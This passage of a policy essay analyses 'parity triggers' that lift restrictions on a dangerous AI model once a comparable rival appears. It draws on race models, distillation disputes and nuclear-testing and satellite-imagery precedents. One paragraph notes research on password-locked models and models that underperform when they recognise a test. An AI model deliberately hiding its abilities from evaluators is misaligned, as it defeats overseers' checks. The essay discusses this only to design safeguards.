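All of this is inference, because there is no known case in which parity changed a release date under the existing clauses. Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect, and no company appears to have said that it used Commitment 6 of the EU Code or OpenAI's marginal-risk clause. Government security reviews have affected releases. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This shows that rules can influence timing, but it is little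 evidence of how a parity rule would affect it.

Some of what closed developers reportedly did in 2026 seems to count against the prediction that they would welcome replication. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*). Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said in an interview with Bennett and Hudgins that leaders at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the alarm about Chinese models and said they wanted a level playing field (*Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*). In public, however, OpenAI signed an open letter in favour of open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposed a ban.

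The lobbying fits the first two rows of the table. These companies were selling most of their models to the public with no parity trigger in place, so a faster rival cost them money. Under a trigger, a company could get its level playing field either by holding its rivals back or by being released from its own restrictions, and only the second would make it want a rival to succeed. I expect a company with one restricted model and ten unrestricted ones would keep lobbying against its rivals.

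### Rivals that want the restriction gone

The example doesn't fit open-weight developers well. Once a developer publishes its weights, any hosting company can sell access to the model, so the developer never has the market to itself. Open-weight developers usually publish for other reasons, and some of those reasons lead them to move faster because of the trigger.

Suppose a company sells the chips that models run on, and earns 3 a month from each comparable model on public sale, whoever made it. If it publishes its own open model at month 5 instead of month 9, it gains 12 under the fixed term (30 against 18). Under the trigger it gains 24 (39 against 15), because its release also brings the restricted model to market four months sooner. Nvidia has a roughly similar interest. Forlini observes that more capable and widely available models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia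 might come to depend on open models as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips.

Companies that build products on other companies' models also gain from having more suppliers. An executive at Replit, one such company, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Such a company might pay an open-weight developer to hurry. In the original example, a closed rival would have more reason to rush under the trigger than under the fixed term if each month that the restricted model was free of restrictions were worth more than 6 to the rival. A cloud company that hoped to resell the model might well value each month that highly.

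The trigger could make developers race for prestige. A finding by a public institute that a model equals the best restricted one would be a valuable advertisement, and a fixed term produces no such finding. But a developer that is sure to get this title at month 9 has little reason to hurry. The title makes developers race only when several of them are close, and then a title worth more than 24 would outweigh the trigger's advantage in the example.

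At least one observer sees releasing a model as a way to change policy. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, feared that the US government would soon ban or indefinitely delay stronger open models. He urged American companies with a business reason to publish open models, such as Microsoft and Meta, to release one comparable to the Chinese models as soon as possible, so that officials would stop seeing open models as a Chinese problem. His appeal didn't involve a parity clause, and it isn't evidence that any company acted on it.

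### What a government might do

A government that wants its restriction to last has a reason to slow any model that might count as comparable. Familiar methods include tighter controls on chip exports and a designation of Chinese models as a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the US government (Albergotti 2026, *Washington confronts China's open-source models*). Axios reports that in 2025 officials considered making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, before colleagues opposed to regulation blocked the idea.

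Only some of these measures would delay attackers' access to a comparable model. Fewer chips might delay the development of such a model. A ban on using it in America would keep it from law-abiding companies, but a criminal could still download it, as Lambert points out. A clause should therefore count any model that attackers can get, whatever its legal status. Otherwise a government could extend a restriction indefinitely by outlawing each comparable model as it appeared.

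A government that regrets a restriction could end it by paying for a comparable domestic open model. This would be a roundabout way to repeal a rule, but it might be politically easier than admitting the rule was a mistake.

### What the race models add

None of the formal models of AI races discussed here contains a parity trigger, but they help show which parts of the release game matter. The simplest is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the teams' enmity.

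If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses:

> s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) set to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, removing the risk. Enmity is the difference in value to a team between winning and seeing someone else win, so a rule that shrinks the prize for being first should make teams more careful. The parity trigger shrinks that prize for the closed rival in the release game, but enlarges it for a rival that wants the restriction gone.

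In most versions of this model, the risk is higher when teams know more about their rivals. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. When everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. A parity trigger requires regular public measurements of that lead.

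Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do depends on h, a measure of the risk they would run by racing:

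| Risk from racing | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example with h at 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it does slightly better by racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, similarly describes an equilibrium in which both firms race forever because each expects the other never to stop.

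If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build a lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The two papers differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up. Developers watch and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic on this point. Public parity tests would then help sustain restraint, at least among developers who fear the same disaster.

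The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model begins like a parity trigger. A leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research pauses while the follower develops at full speed and catches up. Both firms then hold themselves to the pace of safety research, whereas a parity trigger usually places no limit on either firm once the follower has caught up. This difference matters most for a pause like the one in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, which can end because the lead has gone. It matters less for a limit on who may use one finished model.

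People playing such a game respond to more than the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers chose in each round between a safe step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Neither of the main predictions was confirmed. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind.

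The opponent's influence was a more robust result than the effect of position, which was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. If companies behave similarly, a rival may cut corners because it is losing, even when the trigger has removed most of the profit from hurrying. But the volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that rushes out a cyber model puts other people at risk, which could make it more careful or less.

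### The least cautious developer

Developers can release too much even if none of them is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, it still goes ahead as soon as one agent overestimates it badly enough. For N agents the probability is:

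> P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is each agent's chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. With four agents, P is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82.

The same logic applies when any of several developers could publish a dangerous model. The developer most optimistic about safety decides whether one is released, and a parity trigger then allows the others to release theirs. Suppose five developers have comparable models and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that release is safe. Without a trigger, an average of 0.8 models are released. If the first release ends the restriction on the other four and they all release their models too, the average is 2.9. The later releases would probably add less harm than the first, but they could still add some.

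A rule could require two independent comparators. In this example, that would cut the chance of ending the restriction by mistake from 58 to 18 per cent. This requirement makes sense for closed comparators but is harder to justify for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

The risk of a harmful release depends heavily on how independent the developers' errors are. Developers read the same research and often hire the same people, so they may make similar errors. If they all made exactly the same error, five developers would be no more likely to release a harmful model than one. Commercial pressure increases the risk, since real developers are not altruistic like those in the model.

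In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that people in this position defer to laws or other institutions that prevent anyone from acting alone, even if they privately disagree. Under a parity trigger, the group instead defers to the developer that acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. If a restriction was a mistake, a developer that acts alone may benefit everyone by making it pointless, but the trigger works the same way when the developer is reckless.

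### Copying as a route to parity

A restricted developer that wanted a comparable model to appear could simply leave its defences against distillation weak. Suppose that, in the release game, copying lets the rival release at month 5 instead of month 9. Preventing the copying raises an unrestricted developer's payoff by 24, but lowers the payoff of a developer under the trigger by 16.

American developers have complained about copying. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's breakdown: over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.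 MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made similar allegations in a memo to Congress that month.

In June, Anthropic told officials in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign yet, and that distillation could help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner.

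Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's distillation charge against a Chinese firm an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in China's Global Times). In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

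Chinese officials and executives are not the only sceptics. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the claims, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Lambert considers the campaign against distillation an attempt to get regulators to protect incumbents, and complains that Anthropic has shared little technical evidence. But he takes seriously the possibility of Chinese developers copying Mythos's narrow cyber abilities into an open model.

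How much copying contributed to any Chinese model is unknown. Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 per cent of the traffic by Anthropic's figures, yet it makes some of the strongest open models. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the copied material and comparing the results. None of the accusers appears to have published such a comparison, and they probably couldn't, since they don't have the Chinese companies' training data.

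How much copying helps rivals catch up affects how long a restriction lasts. A rival can copy only the outputs it can get, so limiting a model to vetted users makes it harder to copy. If copying helps a lot, a strict limit on access may delay the comparable model that would end the restriction. If it helps little, a comparable model will appear at about the same time however few people can use the restricted one.

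A model copied from the restricted one should still count as a comparable model, because refusing to count it would punish the excluded users for the developer's failure to prevent copying. To stop the developer from profiting by carelessness, the clause could require it to maintain its defences against distillation and impose a fine if it doesn't.

### Whether foreign developers would move a ceiling

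In July 2026, officials in Washington discussed a ceiling on AI capabilities at the level of the leading Chinese open models. It is unclear whether Chinese developers would have wanted to raise that ceiling.

A Chinese company that published a better model would have allowed American competitors to publish equally good ones. That would have given it a small reason to keep its best model private or publish a weaker version. But a strong open model also brings customers and prestige, and Chinese companies have published strong models for those reasons with no ceiling in place. Most of them would probably have carried on as before, raising the ceiling as a side effect.

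The Chinese government would also have gained little from deliberately raising the ceiling, as long as American developers could publish only what China already had. But if the rule allowed a margin, so that American models could be 10 per cent better than Chinese ones, a Chinese developer could publish a model, wait for the better American one, build on its weights and publish again. Both sides, and everyone else, would get each improvement for free.

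Chinese developers could also have stalled American open releases at the same level, however safe those releases were, by no longer publishing their own best models. Lambert thinks Chinese companies are sensitive to risk, so they might do this out of caution, without any thought of American rules.

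## Whether the trigger rewards concealment and false claims

If a parity trigger counts only publicly available models, a rival can build a model comparable to the restricted one and keep it private, so the restriction stays in place while the rival still has its model. Others gain if a judge mistakenly accepts a weak model as comparable and the restriction ends too early.

### Who gains from each error

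| Who | What they might do | Effect on the restriction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival | Hide its model, or make it look weak in tests | Lasts too long | A competitor stays off the market |
| Foreign state | Keep a comparable model secret | Lasts too long | Another country's companies stay restricted |
| Vetted user | Understate the comparator | Lasts too long | It keeps its advantage over excluded firms |
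| Restricted developer | Overstate a rival's model | Ends too early | It can sell to everyone |
| Excluded user | Overstate the comparator | Ends too early | Access to the restricted model |
| Open-weight developer | Overstate its own model | Ends too early | Prestige and customers |

Overstatement is easier to handle than concealment because anyone who claims parity has to name a comparable model, which the judge can test. Such claims are more likely to rest on selective tests, as critics said AISLE's did, than on invented results, so the judge needs to control the test conditions. A vetted user's opinion is harder to check because few outsiders have used the restricted model, but a judge that runs its own tests doesn't need that opinion.

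A developer can prevent a petition by keeping its model secret, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it. In the release game, the rival earned 10 a month while it sold alone and 4 after the restriction ended, so it would do best by selling its model and hiding only the ability that the parity test measures.

That kind of hiding is technically possible. Researchers have trained models to do badly at a chosen skill unless the prompt contains a password, and have often recovered the skill with a little extra training. A judge can try the extra training on any open-weight model, but with a closed model it needs help from the developer, which may be the one hiding the ability. Researchers also study whether models might underperform without anyone intending it, for instance because they recognise a test. The restriction would then last too long even though nobody had lied.

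### Replication in secret

The invented clause for Model R counts only open-weight models. If a foreign intelligence service secretly trained a model as good as R at breaking into networks, or stole R's weights, the clause would not end the restrictions on R, even though one of the most dangerous possible users would then have the capability.

A drafter could ignore the secret model because the public still lacks the capability. This makes sense when the restriction is meant to stop many attackers with modest resources, such as ransomware gangs. The intelligence service is unlikely to share its model with them, so the restriction still prevents their attacks.

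A drafter could instead count the secret model because the dangerous actor already has it. This makes sense for an export control meant only to keep a capability from one foreign military. It also makes sense for a pause that lasts only while a developer is ahead, like the one in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, because an unreleased model can end that lead too.

The trigger can count a secret model without opening the restricted one to everyone. Suppose the intelligence service carries out 10 successful attacks on hospitals a year. If every hospital were vetted and could use R to find its own flaws, only 4 would succeed. If anyone could use R, the service might succeed just twice, but criminals would add another 40 successful attacks, for a total of 42. Evidence that a hostile state has caught up is therefore usually a reason to vet more defenders quickly.

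### The nuclear-testing law of 1992

The United States has had a law with a similar trigger for more than 30 years. Section 507 of Public Law 102-377, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, temporarily halted underground nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* described the plan as a nine-month halt, followed by up to 15 safety tests over three years and a final cut-off on 30 September 1996.

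The ban on American underground nuclear tests ends if another country conducts a nuclear test after the cut-off date. The U.S. Code bars American tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Congress has since renumbered the clause, but the original wording remains.

This trigger depends on what other countries do, not on whether their capability is comparable. A single test of a crude device by any other country would be enough to lift the ban. The clause sets no minimum size for the explosion, names no judge and includes no delay. It also doesn't restore the ban if the other country stops testing.

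India met the condition on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested later that month. According to Physics World, the international monitoring network was only partly built, but it automatically picked out the explosions of 11, 28 and 30 May from about 70,000 seismic events. On a plain reading of the clause, the ban on American tests ended with the 11 May explosion.

Both governments appear to have exaggerated. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reported an analysis by Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, who used records from 22 monitoring stations. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of high explosive:

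| Tests in 1998 | Announced total | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | About 55 kilotons | At most 15 |
| India, 13 May | 0.8 kilotons | No explosion detected |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 |

India had announced two small tests on 13 May. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that a station 750 kilometres away in Pakistan should have recorded even a 10-ton explosion at the site, but recorded nothing. India later said it had set off the devices in a sand dune, which could have muffled a somewhat larger blast, though probably not one of 800 tons.

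The exaggeration made no difference to the American clause, because one explosion of any size was enough to trigger it. A clause that required a hydrogen bomb test would have been much harder to apply. Wallace thought the blast of 11 May was too small to be a hydrogen bomb, but several weapons and testing experts replied that seismic records alone couldn't settle the question. An AI clause is also harder to apply than the American one, because it depends on how good a rival's model is as well as whether it exists.

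The US did not resume testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes a voluntary moratorium that successive presidents have continued since 1992. The US has also signed, but not ratified, a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. By its own count, it carried out 1,054 tests before the moratorium. It now checks its weapons with simulations and with experiments that produce no nuclear yield. In 2024 the head of the agency responsible for the weapons said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

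The US therefore had little use for its regained freedom to test, and might have lost by testing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in 2025 that renewed American testing would let Russia and China test too and catch up. An AI company with a finished model it can't sell is in a very different position, so American restraint after 1998 is weak evidence that such a company would hold back once its restriction ended.

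### Accusations of hidden tests

In August 1997 a false alarm nearly triggered the end of the American ban on nuclear testing, which was still in force because no foreign state had openly tested since the cut-off. On 20 August, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright formally told Russia that an underground nuclear explosion had probably taken place four days earlier at its Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya. Van der Vink and colleagues explain that the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 kilometres from the test site.

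Satellites had observed what looked like test preparations at the site. By chance, the earthquake and the site were almost the same distance from a Finnish station that the US used to monitor Russia. American analysts relied only on stations in their own system. Data from a second Finnish station put the event at least 80 kilometres from the site, and a prototype of the international data centre had enough information within hours to place it offshore.

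The US government nevertheless took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). During that time, a president who wanted to test could have argued that the ban had ended, and the clause named nobody to check the claim. Independent seismologists with open data reached the right answer before the government did, which is a good argument for letting outsiders examine the evidence in AI cases too.

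Very small explosions present the opposite problem, because they may go undetected. The treaty's monitoring body, CTBTO (2026), says its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. According to Rudaw, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said in April 2026 that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

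A current dispute concerns an event below it. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior US official, alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test at its Lop Nor site in June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported his claim that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. He cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away.

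Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought it might have been a natural event. CTBTO (2026) counted two events, 12 seconds apart, and said the data could not establish their cause with confidence. The test-ban treaty would allow further checks, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. China denies testing and calls the accusation a pretext for new American tests.

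President Trump said in October 2025 that the US would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. If he meant explosive tests, the US would be matching secret tests that nobody had publicly proved. The Congressional Research Service found in December that it was still unclear what would change. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators in March 2026 that Russian and Chinese testing put the US at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also told them that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like.

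The US then mostly tried to get better evidence. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the administration was pushing for China and the US to visit each other's nuclear sites. By then the US appears not to have carried out any nuclear explosion following the instruction.

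Acting on the accusation first would have been risky, because a false report of parity can become true if someone acts on it. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in October 2025 that his country would "respond in kind" if others tested. If the United States had tested in response to a foreign test that never happened, Russia would have had a real test to respond to. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing a model because it wrongly believes a rival has an equivalent. The published model would then be a real comparator for everyone else.

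### What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the government responsible admits to it, but a model running in its developer's data centre leaves no comparable trace. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that released models attract users, researchers and journalists, whose reports help regulators. Regulators can't reliably find out on their own which models exist only in-house or what those models can do.

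Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model as often as they like, whereas seismologists can't repeat the event at Lop Nor. AI tests therefore provide strong evidence about published models, but almost none about the models a rival is most likely to hide.

There is little data on how long developers use models internally before release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the six months OpenAI reported spending on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. That figure doesn't show how much OpenAI's staff used the model during that time. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which gives no dates. If six months were typical, a closed rival that matched a restricted model in month 3 would not be publicly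 visible as a comparable model until month 9.

The gap may grow. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in that study, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only 20 per cent expected a public release. One predicted that companies would sell smaller models trained on the outputs of a stronger private model, partly to prevent copying. Others mentioned pressures that could narrow the gap, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. These are guesses from a small group, but they suggest that a rival's public models could be a poor guide to its progress in the area that matters most for Appendix A.

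The law does require some disclosure. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | What they require for in-house models | Main gap for a parity judge |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | No evaluation data or independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | The same, and no whistleblower protection |
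| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework; serious incident reports | Detailed model reports come only with market release |
| Proposed US federal evaluation law | Regulators may request code, data and weights | Enforcement applies only to external release |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about these models. A judge could read every summary a company filed and still not know whether the company's best internal model was as capable as the restricted one.

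### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make developers report their models' capabilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. For a parity clause, large developers could run the parity test on their strongest internal model and send the results to the testing institute. The law would have to require the test as well as the report, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting a capability by never measuring it.

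A country can enforce this duty only against companies within its reach, so foreign governments and criminals would remain hidden. Ninety days is also a long time when open models trail by only four to eight months. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a shift towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate. Confidential reports reduce that danger but don't remove it, because if the institute ended a developer's pause in response to one, everyone would learn that some rival had caught up.

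Whistleblowers can reveal a model that a company has failed to report, or tests that it has deliberately spoiled. Legal protection for whistleblowers needs to cover these disclosures explicitly, because keeping quiet about a strong model is not necessarily dangerous or illegal. It should also cover contractors and staff who run evaluations, since they are the most likely to notice. An employee's report can establish that a hidden model exists, but rarely that it is comparable, so it should lead to an inspection before any restriction ends. Such a law would not protect employees of a foreign military laboratory.

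The institute can test some rival models without their developers' help. It can download open models and buy access to closed ones through ordinary accounts, ideally ones the developer can't link to a tester. Tests of a closed model would then show only what it does with its filters on. That is close to the right measure for a restriction against ordinary criminals, because a developer that hides an ability from every customer hasn't made it available. The method fails if some customers know how to unlock the hidden ability, and it can't test a model that the company uses only in-house.

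Checking those models requires someone inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. An inspector at an AI company could check which models its staff use and retest the strongest one. This would be the most effective check on a domestic rival but also the most intrusive, and companies would reasonably worry about their trade secrets.

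Penalties work better against false claims than against concealment, because a false petition leaves a signed document. The penalties have to be large, however. Suppose a restricted developer would earn $50 million a month from unrestricted sales, and a dishonest petition has a 10 per cent chance of ending the restriction six months early. The petition's expected gain is then $30 million. If investigators could prove deliberate dishonesty in only one case in five, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to make the petition unprofitable.

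A fine of that size would deter a small security firm with an honest complaint. Petitioners often can't test the restricted model themselves and will sometimes be wrong, so they should be penalized only if they knowingly made false statements or deliberately withheld evidence. The penalty should rise with the petitioner's revenue. The same penalty should apply to a vetted user or rival that lies to keep a restriction in place. Otherwise, they could play down a comparator without risking a fine.

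## What should lapse, how fast, and with what fixed time limit

Penalties and inspections won't prevent every mistaken finding of parity, so it matters how far a single finding can loosen restrictions. Under the invented clause for Model R, any customer can use the model 60 days after a finding. A drafter could write the clause so that a finding loosens restrictions less.

### Five possible effects

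| A parity finding could | For Model R, this might mean |
|---|---|
| End the restriction | Any customer can use the model |
| Widen the circle of vetted users | Small security firms and university researchers can apply for access |
| Lower one safeguard | The filters allow requests to find flaws but still block requests for working attacks |
| Start a review | The Institute must recommend within 90 days whether to keep the limit |
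| Shift the burden of proof | The limit ends on a set date unless the government shows that it still prevents serious harm |

Giving more vetted organisations access helps many of the honest users whom the restriction shuts out, and still excludes anyone who can't pass a check. It carries some risk because vetting is imperfect. If one in 500 organisations that pass is dishonest, expanding access from 200 organisations to 5,000 raises the expected number of dishonest ones from 0.4 to 10.

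Lowering one safeguard makes sense when the comparator matches only part of what the restricted model can do. If an open model finds flaws as well as R but can't turn them into working attacks, there is little reason to keep blocking requests to find flaws, though requests for attacks should stay blocked.

Weak evidence, such as a rival's own benchmark scores, should be enough to start a review, because a review doesn't commit anyone to a decision. But an agency that dislikes the likely answer can let the review drag on, as the Commerce Department apparently did with some findings on foreign availability in the 1980s. Shifting the burden of proof addresses this, because the restriction then ends unless someone defends it. It also leaves the work of gathering evidence to the government and the developer, which can test R.

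### Opening a service can be undone

Satellite companies showed in 2026 how quickly a supplier can restrict a service again. Planet Labs told customers on 9 March that it would hold back new images of Iran and nearby conflict zones for 14 days, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). In April it began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that it was restoring access by July.

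The developer of a closed model can do the same, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The developer can't take back attack code that customers have already generated, but it can stop them from generating more, which it couldn't do if the weights were public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a model restricted is worth 7 units a month until a comparable model appears in month 14. In month 3 the judge wrongly finds that one already exists, and discovers the mistake two months later. If the developer had opened a service, closing it would limit the loss to 14. If it had published the weights, the loss would continue for all 11 months and reach 77, and probably more, because users could also remove the safeguards. A finding that is good enough to open a service may therefore not be good enough to publish weights, so a clause should treat publication as a separate decision.

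### The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment

Satellite imaging has also had a parity trigger since September 1996, when Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment (section 1064 of Public Law 104-201). The amendment lets US agencies license private satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those "available from commercial sources". A finding of parity moves the limit to the comparator's level but keeps the restriction in place, so American companies may match the detail of foreign companies' images but not exceed it.

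The limit applies to image resolution, measured in metres on the ground. At 2 metres, each dot in the image covers a square with 2-metre sides, and a smaller number means a sharper image. Zerbini and Fradley's *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* traces how American officials set the limit. In November 1996, an assessment found 1 metre acceptable because officials considered Russia's 2-metre film images equivalent to 1-metre digital ones. In July 1998, the State and Commerce Departments reversed this and barred 1-metre images, which left the limit at 2 metres.

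In 2006 the government promised to review the foreign market at least once a year and publish the results in the Federal Register, its official journal. Zerbini and Fradley found no published results, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that changed nothing. Meanwhile, from 2012, the European company Airbus sold images from its Pléiades satellites with a resolution of 0.5 metres after processing, and these eventually covered all of Israel and Palestine. South Korea's Kompsat-3A satellite, launched in 2015, reached 0.4 metres after processing, though its archive covered only about 6 per cent of Israel.

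The limit made work harder for Zerbini and Fradley, who were archaeologists. At 2 metres they could see new buildings and farmland but not the pits that looters dig. When they tried to buy sharper images in 2017, one American retailer refused at first, then agreed after further checks. Another said it couldn't sell them Pléiades images sharper than 2 metres, then offered Korean images that were even sharper. The amendment didn't bind such retailers, because they don't need a licence to resell foreign images. Some enforced the limit anyway, which is a reason for a clause to require clear public notice of what remains restricted.

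The Commerce Department published a review in October 2018 that kept the limit. According to the *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the part of the Department that licensed private imaging satellites, very little of the sharper foreign imagery was for sale, customers had to apply for it, and their licences often stopped them from sharing it. The reasoning resembles the argument that a model open only to vetted users shouldn't count as a comparator. But ordinary retailers had offered the archaeologists such images a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the finding.

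For the next review, the regulator tested the market more directly by contacting 16 operators and resellers (Brothers 2020, *Kyl-Bingaman Update*). Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The regulator obtained 12 sample images and had each one independently analysed twice. The measured resolutions differed from the advertised ones by less than 6 centimetres on average, and the sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres.

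The regulator announced the new limit on 25 June 2020. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) formally changed the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 in July, about eight years after Pléiades images went on sale. The few foreign sources sharper than 0.4 metres didn't count because their images were not "readily or consistently available".

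Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) reported an Israeli defence official's warning of a possible security risk. The warning carries less weight than it would have in 1998, because an enemy willing to pay could already buy such images. It still carries some weight, because American companies supply free services such as Google Earth that anyone can use. However, permission to supply sharp images has not automatically made them available. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, from the project both archaeologists worked for, reports that sharp open-access images of Gaza remain limited.

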